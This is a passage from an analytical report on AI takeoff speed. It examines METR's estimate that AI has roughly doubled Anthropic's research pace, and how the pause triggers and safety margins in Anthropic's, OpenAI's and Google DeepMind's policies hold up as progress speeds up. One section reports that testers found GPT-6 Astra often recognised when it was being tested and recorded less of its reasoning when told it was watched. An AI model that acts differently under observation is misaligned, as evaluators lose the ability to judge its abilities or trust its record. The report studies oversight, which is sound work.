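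Ord also warns that returns measured over a limited period cannot confirm or rule out an approaching explosion, because they may change later. He suggests requiring developers to report their generation times. These reports seem a useful addition to estimates of *r*, since a company can measure the length of its development cycle much more easily than the returns to an hour of research.

### Model generations in one year

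These forecasts are easier to compare with what learning from deployment requires when they are expressed in model generations, with one generation defined as the progress that now takes 4.5 months.

| Case | Generations in a year | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8, first year after full automation | 2.4 | 155 days |
| *r* = 1, or today's pace | 2.7 | 137 days |
| *r* = 1.5 in the simple model, first year | 3.5 | 106 days |
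| Chan and colleagues' averages, first year | 3.7 | 99 days |
| Three years of progress in one | 8 | 46 days |
| Ten years of progress in one, or a steady tenfold pace | 27 | 14 days |

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took 38 days to announce its first new controls and 121 days to introduce Control Room. If three years of progress happened in one, the first controls would only just be ready before the next generation of models, and two new generations would exist before Control Room. At the tenfold pace, two new generations would exist before the first controls and eight before Control Room.

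In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first year produces only one more generation than it would at today's pace, and most of the acceleration comes afterwards. A new generation takes about 50 days at the end of that year and 14 days five months later. A developer that relied on its recent experience to judge how much time it had for corrections would therefore overestimate it. An initial speed-up would make all of this happen sooner.

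A minimum training time for each new model would slow the sequence down, but it could make each step larger. Suppose that research ran at ten times today's pace and every new model needed a three-month training run. The developer would build four models a year, with enough time between them for many corrections. But each model would be about a hundred times as efficient as the last, an improvement of between six and seven doublings. The real figure would probably be smaller, because a new model can't join the research until its training ends. Still, Ord expects larger jumps between releases to remove society's opportunity to learn from AI of intermediate power. If slow training is the only friction, the developer has more time between systems, but the systems are less alike, so lessons from one are less useful for the next. A shortage of compute for experiments would help more, because it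 would slow the research itself, leaving time between models while keeping the steps small.

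## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Outsiders can only guess at the returns to research effort because the companies hold the data needed to estimate them. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine much of its data. The result, published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside estimate so far of how much AI has sped up a leading developer's research.

### What METR measured

METR's team, equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's list of its evidence, which included test scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains, computing power used for training, spending on AI agents,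 and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered the material too sensitive.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability on a single scale, so a model can get a score without taking every test. According to hugobowne's notes on the method, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes.

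METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. EconoTimes reports that reasonable changes in method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would be barely any acceleration. METR also warned that AECI may not reflect progress on less clearly defined work, that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Each of these would make the estimate overstate how much faster useful ability is growing.

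### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious ordinary explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in speed, the figure could be as low as 1.24 (for a total speedup of 1.3) or as high as 2.6 (for a total speedup of 3). The low end is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

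In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's speed-up may be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning that OpenAI had already seen. On the public index, the roughly twofold acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's trend changed by a similar factor about a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

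This explanation also implies that Anthropic's doubling was not a second doubling for the industry, so the industry's best scores are not rising at four times the original rate. nostalgebraist estimates that Anthropic is now improving somewhat faster than OpenAI has since 2024, which makes Anthropic's acceleration much less than twofold relative to the industry's recent pace.

Nostalgebraist's account fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, which rests partly on evidence he couldn't see. Both explanations could be partly right if the effect of the new training methods faded as AI's help grew, though that timing would be somewhat coincidental. The 80% figure seems too high to rely on until somebody can publish the evidence behind it.

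METR also looked for limits on further progress and saw no sign that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This finding is relevant to the dispute over whether a shortage of experiments will stop an intelligence explosion, and it is better informed than an analysis of published headcounts and rental prices. However, METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more information, and says it isn't confident in its present view.

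### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the removed material, and the findings did depend on it.

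Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing a technique that doubled the pace of AI progress would hurt everyone who wants more time.

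Still, a reader has to take much of the report on trust. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It also reports disagreements within METR's team. Outsiders can see a change in Anthropic's trend on the public index, so they don't have to rely on METR alone for the claim that progress has sped up. But they have to rely on it almost entirely for the findings about AI's share of the speed-up and the absence of bottlenecks, which matter most for what happens next.

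Mowshowitz thinks Congress should demand the unredacted report. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without publishing anything useful to a competitor, which seems better than either full publication or none.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's automation index estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, but this is only a rough guide to how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also, leading a quarter of the work does not mean Claude produced a quarter of the progress, since AI may lead mostly the easier tasks or add work nobody would have bothered to do before.

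Even if AI did its 26% of the work instantly, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. A speedup of 1.7 times requires AI to also speed up the work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that most of the gain comes from AI assisting researchers.

Anthropic has also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this implies for researchers' total output. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and found that coding agents alone more than doubled output in every economic model he tried. He noted that others at METR disagreed and that nobody else had checked the math.

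How much AI-written code speeds up research depends heavily on how much code contributes to research output. In a simple model where code has a weight of one third and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. With a weight of one tenth, the same increase in code adds only 23%. AI-written code may also be longer than necessary, which would make the eightfold figure too high.

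OpenAI said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, so "intern" is a fair description. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning and alignment.

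Sceptics' best evidence also comes from OpenAI's data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with records of how OpenAI and Google staff use AI. He finds that the real tasks AI can complete are much shorter than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

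Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published comparable records, so he doesn't refute METR's finding. But he shows why an index of well-specified tasks is a poor guide to research, which is often badly specified. Anthropic's models could have improved twice as fast on the index but much less than twice as fast at the work its researchers find hardest.

### Why staff surveys are weak evidence

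*Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 in August 2025, and found that they could fully hand over up to 20% of their tasks to AI, mostly tedious ones. By October 2026, according to the Indian Express, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. EconoTimes and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) give 12 as the highest estimate rather than the average.

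METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought in informal Slack polls, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also thought the staff survey provided little evidence. It cited the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the difficulty people have in judging their own gains.

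METR (2025) ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers worked on their own projects, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not for others. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, yet they believed it was making them faster. The result shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. It doesn't show that AI still slows programmers down, because the tools dated from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since.

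A twelvefold gain for individuals could come with a much smaller gain for the company. Suppose AI makes 45% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't change the rest. The work as a whole then goes about 1.7 times as fast, which happens to match the figure Lifland and colleagues derive. Even if AI did that 45% infinitely fast, the work as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast. On these assumptions, we would learn very little about the pace of research from future answers of 20 or 50 times, and AI would need to take on new kinds of task to speed research up much more.

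### Whether this is recursive self-improvement

At Anthropic, AI already helps people build better AI (the weak form of recursion) but does not do the research by itself (the strong form). METR said that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on its own, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

The weak form depends on how good a developer's models are and how much computing power it uses to run them. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use perhaps 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary customers when they run their own AI, and can do much more with the same model. Some of the recent speed-up may therefore come from using more compute to run agents. That source of growth is temporary, because a company that has raised agents from 1% of its research compute to 50% can only double the share once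 more. After that, it needs more chips or more efficient models, and chips that are running agents can't run experiments.

Several forecasters nevertheless expect the strong form soon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors wrote on 10 November that METR's figures put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extended Anthropic's automation index and reached a similar date, with Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation by the end of that year.

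Extrapolating from that index is risky. The share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, and at that rate of five points a month it would reach 100% in November 2027. But new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, and the standard S-curve through the same two figures passes 90% in January 2027. Neither projection allows for the possibility that the last tasks are by far the hardest to hand over, as Naam's evidence suggests they may be. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is based on more than a curve through two points, but it still uses METR's judgement of AI's share, the least certain number in the report, as its input.

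### A faster rate, a rising rate or a jump

The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025. Several histories could produce a 29-point gain in one year, but they lead to very different gains the next year. The figures below are rounded.

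| What happened in the past year | Rate at the end of that year | Gain in the next year if the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 14 points, then the old rate | 15 points a year | 15 points |
| A jump of 5 points and a faster steady rate | 24 points a year | 24 points |
| A faster steady rate throughout | 29 points a year | 29 points |
| A rate that rose steadily from 15 | 43 points a year | 57 points |

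Only the last row describes the self-reinforcing process that the theory of an intelligence explosion requires.

METR's data count against the first row. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue for one step up at Mythos and no change in the rate, but that the unreleased models contradict this because they keep improving at the faster pace. dprkay agrees that there was more than a jump. He thinks the data also fit quite well with a substantial jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, a pattern close to the second row. He also suspects that two of the internal models are versions of public ones. If so, the chart contains fewer independent observations than it seems to.

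There are some hints that the rate is rising. Anthropic's published estimate went from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card to 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, and METR got 1.9 after adding newer models. METR also thinks AI's share of the acceleration has been growing. But all three estimates lie within METR's confidence interval, and different people made them from different data. OpenAI's trend is another reason for caution, since it roughly doubled in 2024 and then, on nostalgebraist's reading, stayed straight.

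The evidence supports a faster rate at Anthropic fairly well, a rising rate weakly, and a jump only as part of the explanation. The next change will probably be harder to measure. Based on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

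Even a steady doubling of the pace leaves less time to correct mistakes. During the 11 weeks of METR's assessment, Anthropic would have made as much progress as it used to make in about 21 weeks. If the rate is rising, even more progress would happen while people waited for better evidence. Over the following six months, the steady path in the table adds about 15 points and the rising path about 25, which should be enough to tell them apart. By then, on the rising path, Anthropic would already have made the equivalent of 20 months of progress at the old rate.

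## Pause triggers and safety margins: what each threshold assumes about speed

The largest AI developers have published conditions under which they will add safeguards, slow down or stop. They wrote most of these conditions when AI was improving more slowly than Anthropic's models are now. When AI improves faster, a warning that would have left plenty of time to respond can leave almost none.

### How much time a warning buys

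A trigger is a stated capability or event that obliges a developer to do something. It has to come before the danger it warns of, and the time between the two is the safety margin. The trigger works if

detection time + response time < safety margin.

Detection time is the time between a model reaching the trigger and the people who can act finding out. Response time is how long they then need to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

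Developers can usually estimate a margin only as an amount of progress. They might think a dangerous model is six months of improvement away at the usual rate. That margin lasts three months if progress becomes twice as fast, and about 18 days if it becomes ten times as fast. In general, if a margin is worth *M* months at the old rate, and detection and response take *D* and *R* months, the trigger works as long as progress is less than *M*/(*D* + *R*) times as fast as before.

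Suppose a developer with a six-month margin takes one month to notice the problem and five months to build new safeguards. Its trigger works only if progress doesn't speed up at all. If the developer instead responds by pausing the training of more capable models, which takes a week, the same trigger works until progress is almost five times as fast. Pausing allows for a larger speedup because the margin stops shrinking while the developer builds the safeguards. It does nothing about rivals, though, or about a model that is already dangerous.

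Acceleration makes it harder to calculate how long a safety margin will last. Suppose progress is at its old rate when the trigger fires, and the rate then rises by the same amount each month, doubling after three months. A margin that would last six months at the old rate lasts about 3.7 months. A developer that divided the margin by the speed when the trigger fired would overestimate its time by more than two months.

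A developer that tests on fixed dates can use up its whole safety margin between two tests. If it tests after a fixed amount of progress instead, the tests come more often as progress speeds up. But people still have to run each test, argue about the result and respond, and those steps don't automatically get faster.

### Anthropic's buffers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models get more dangerous. Under the original version, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, the computing power needed to train an equally good model without better methods. It would also do so every three months to catch gains from tools and later training. It designed the warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would appear,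 and it promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

We can convert these buffers into time using Anthropic's later estimate that the effective compute behind the world's best model grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes six months. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level in one test and crosses it right after. Effective compute then grows fourfold before the next test, leaving only a 1.5-fold increase before the model reaches the dangerous level.

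| Speed relative to 2018–2024 | Full sixfold buffer | What is left after a worst-case test |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| Twice | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Five times | 36 days | 8 days |
| Ten times | 18 days | 4 days |

If Anthropic needed three weeks to run the tests and stop training, the 2023 policy would have worked up to about twice the historical speed.

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. The reason was reasonable, but the change made the policy more dependent on slow progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the commitment to pause, under which the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

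Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced much of the earlier policy with regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. It also separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it made pausing depend on Anthropic's lead over its competitors. This change calls for a much larger safety margin, because a developer that intends to continue needs enough warning to finish its safeguards, rather than just enough to notice the danger and stop. To get the same protection from the new policy, Anthropic would have to set its triggers much earlier or build its safeguards much faster.

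### The threshold for accelerated research

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways AI can meet the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which means that Anthropic observes or expects two years of progress in one year, compared with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

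The word "expects" matters because a developer that waited to observe a doubling would lose most of its warning. If progress speeds up steadily from its old rate, then by the time a full year contains two years' worth of progress, the current pace is already three times the old one. A margin that would have lasted six months at the old pace then lasts two.

Attributing a speedup to AI is harder because, as Hyperdimensional points out, leading developers have also enormously expanded the computing power that runs their agents. If a company doubles its speed by running many more agents, someone could credit the AI or the chips. Whether the threshold applies depends on which one gets the credit, although the lost time is the same either way.

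Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to Zinner, the company plans to record all critical AI development, use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by staff or models, carry out ambitious security research, assess alignment systematically, and test its safeguards better than outside bug hunters can. The policy states no safety margin, so nobody can calculate the speed of progress at which it would fail. But the target dates in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap make it possible to calculate how large a margin these plans need. The monitoring system is due on 1 January 2027, and tighter security across the company is due on 1 July 2027. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November 2026, 52 days before the first date and almost eight months before the second. If AI progresses at twice the old speed, the security work will be ready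 in time only if the danger is at least 15 months of progress at the old speed beyond the threshold. At ten times the old speed, the danger must be more than six years of such progress beyond it.

Anthropic's goals show that work on some safeguards speeds up more than work on others. Anthropic finished its goal for testing safeguards more than two months early by building an automated attacker. On the same questions and the same biological-weapons safeguards, the attacker matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. Security work was slower. In May, Anthropic postponed an experiment with extremely secure working environments from mid-May to the end of September, and doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October it had built a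 prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments, but it hadn't focused on the matching physical security. An isolated network that takes two years to build won't be ready in time if the trigger allows a six-month margin, so such work has to start well before the trigger fires.

### OpenAI's levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a High and a Critical level for each type of serious danger. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject.

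A model counts as High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, cites OpenAI as saying that its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. That is more than one assistant's work per researcher, but OpenAI described the agents as interns in September, so whether they count as High depends on how a day of an agent's work compares with a mid-career engineer's.

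OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of that pace is a new generation every four weeks. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

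Halting is a strong response that would work at quite high speeds if the trigger fired early, but the speed-based trigger fires late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate by the time it fired, or 30 months if research were running at ten times the 2024 speed. If research settled at four times the 2024 speed, the trigger would never fire, even though a safety margin of six months at the 2024 speed would last only six weeks.

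The test for a superhuman researcher could trigger earlier, but it relies on the model showing what it can do. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. These findings don't show that Astra was hiding research ability, but they do make a low score weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks that ability.

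OpenAI also relies less on a fixed testing schedule than it once did. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, or about every ten weeks at Anthropic's historical rate of growth. The 2025 version ties testing more closely to new models and significant changes, and uses automated tests to keep up.

The best evidence about OpenAI's margins comes from its models' hacking abilities. On 18 August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company said it was tightening the controls around its research systems and preparing another version of its framework, with its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI was therefore still working out its rules as its models reached the level those rules were meant for. Deciding which safeguards are adequate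 is part of the response time. A company can do that work years in advance, but OpenAI hadn't, so it had to stop. The existing framework did at least help, because it required safeguards during development and not only before release.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to building the safety margin into the trigger. For each early-warning test, it sets an alert threshold below the Critical Capability Level. A model that passes the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of testing, so the gap between the two should take at least one testing interval to cross.

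In the first version, from May 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. At the 35-fold annual rate, the compute interval is again six months. If Google needed five months to prepare its defences after an alert, that interval would be long enough until progress became about 1.2 times as fast. If progress were ten times as fast, Google could probably automate enough of the testing to keep to its schedule, but it would have only 18 days to prepare its defences.

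*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google thought later revisions might reach the full threshold within a few months, and it accelerated its defensive work. The alert worked as an early warning should, but it didn't require Google to hold the model back.

The levels for AI research are less well suited to early warning. In 2024 Google described a model that *could* significantly speed up research at a leading laboratory, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The September 2025 version describes a model that *has been used* to speed up AI progress substantially, for instance to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The number is lower, but the acceleration now has to be observed first, so the threshold gives less warning. A separate level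 covers AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Google also added a useful requirement in 2025. At these levels, it will review a safety case before large-scale internal use as well as before release, so the rule covers the stage at which automated research would start.

Google considers itself some way from both levels. Its model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists each as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which estimates a roughly 31% chance that Google will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

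### Anthropic at its own line

Of the three, only Anthropic has had its approach to a research threshold examined in detail by outsiders. METR's first review covered the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument, and it would probably have disagreed with both if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed research up a great deal before automating it fully. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. That evidence is reassuring about the model, but evidence that arrives after a release can't trigger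 a decision to stop it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August addressed partial acceleration, and Anthropic had updated the threshold by then. The report, published on 14 August, covered models up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, commented that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because the models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests. Anthropic's report also disclosed a gap in one of the company's biological and chemical safeguards that nobody had noticed for eleven months, which is longer than any margin discussed here. Detection time matters for broken safeguards as well as for new capabilities.

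According to Zinner, Anthropic reported signs that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR, which saw the private version of the report, concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR therefore found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Mowshowitz reports, however, that METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote after reading her colleagues' wider study that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

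Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate of roughly double has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The outcome therefore depends on whether a developer treats a threshold as met when the evidence is uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them, which is the right approach when a measurement is inconclusive. Had it done the same in July 2026, it would have declared the threshold met about four months earlier.

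In the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it announced in the listing documents that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort.

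Declaring a threshold met on the basis of a forecast is good practice because it protects the safety margin, but how much margin was left in this case is unknown. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR couldn't publish the forecasts it had seen. If the threshold was actually crossed on 15 July, and the danger was six months further on at the old rate of progress, then at twice that rate the margin would have run out in mid-October, before METR published its review and before Anthropic made its announcement.

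The consequences were also unclear. A trigger should settle the response in advance, but Anthropic had to work out its response after this one had fired. It told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November to publish an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety measures, "in the coming weeks". The delayed training run and waiting period that Amodei announced on 30 November were voluntary.

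### Lines that move

Rodriguez objects that the companies set their own thresholds, judge whether their own models have crossed them, and can move the thresholds at any time. The record supports her. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model in May 2025 without keeping that promise. Anthropic's older threshold for automated research covered AI that could do the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while the current one requires AI that could replace all its researchers or double the pace of progress. OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model with more than a medium risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after the 2025 revision, OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

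The developers' replies are partly convincing. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that it had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4, although it hadn't written the detailed warning tests it once promised. Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. Companies should correct bad thresholds, and some of the changes have made them stricter. Comparing a model with an entry-level researcher is a poor way to measure danger if what matters is the speed of progress, and the current rule covers acceleration from many partial contributions.

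The argument about competitors is stronger in principle but more troubling in practice. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. OpenAI says that before relaxing its requirements it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These conditions are sensible for a rare exception, but leading developers are only a few months apart, and any of them can cite the others as a reason to continue. When a trigger fires, a rival will usually have a similar model or be about to have one, so the exception will be available in most of the cases the trigger was meant for.

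*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the Tech Trenches blog, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's recent delay. Outsiders did not see the original date or the work that was supposed to justify moving it, and Anthropic alone decides when that work is finished. The blog gives the delay some credence because the company also described one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The same argument for enforceable disclosure applies to the acceleration threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom, so the public learned of the decision from a document that securities law required the company to get right.

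Rodriguez would have an independent auditor or a government body set and enforce the thresholds. She also warns that such checkpoints may come too late, because a model that reaches one already exists and could be stolen or try to escape. An independent body could reduce this problem by requiring each developer to state how far its trigger is from the danger and how long detection and response take. Anyone could then calculate how fast progress would have to be for the trigger to fail, and regulators could require a slowdown as the measured pace approached that speed. Anthropic's acceleration threshold already provides the measurement. If Anthropic finds that the pace of progress has doubled, its margins for biological weapons and hacking will last half as long, and it should retest for those dangers twice as often.

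In October, Anthropic wrote that speed itself could become an important risk factor. It committed to either publish proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 or explain why it had decided not to.

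## Takeoff speed as a result of racing and of choice

Developers partly choose the pace of AI development, so Anthropic can make proposals about it. Each developer decides how much of its computing power and staff to spend on making models more capable, how soon a new model starts helping to build the next one, and whether to use a lead over its rivals to work on safety. Nobody can choose the returns to research effort, which depend on how hard good ideas are to find.

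These decisions can change takeoff speed a lot. In the formula Chan and colleagues use, the rate of progress depends on the effective number of researchers raised to the power *λ*. A developer that moves half its automated researchers from capabilities to safety slows capability progress by 29% if *λ* is 0.5, by half if it is 1 and by 62% if it is 1.4. The difference grows over time, because slower progress leaves the developer with fewer automated researchers later. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since some safety research also makes models more capable.

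Anthropic has made some of these choices on a modest scale. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company recently moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

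### Building early so that takeoff is slow

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at the company thought the safest combination was AGI soon and a slow takeoff. He expected coordination to be easier if AGI came soon, and takeoff to be slower because there would be less of a compute overhang, which is unused computing power that lets capabilities jump once somebody uses it.

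Suppose that the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, and that governments ban larger training runs for three years while chip production continues. When the ban ends, a developer can immediately train a system with eight times as much computing power as before. It never builds the systems it would otherwise have trained with two and four times as much, so it loses the chance to learn from them. The ban doesn't make the most powerful system arrive sooner, since without it the developer would have had the same chips by then and three more years of experience.

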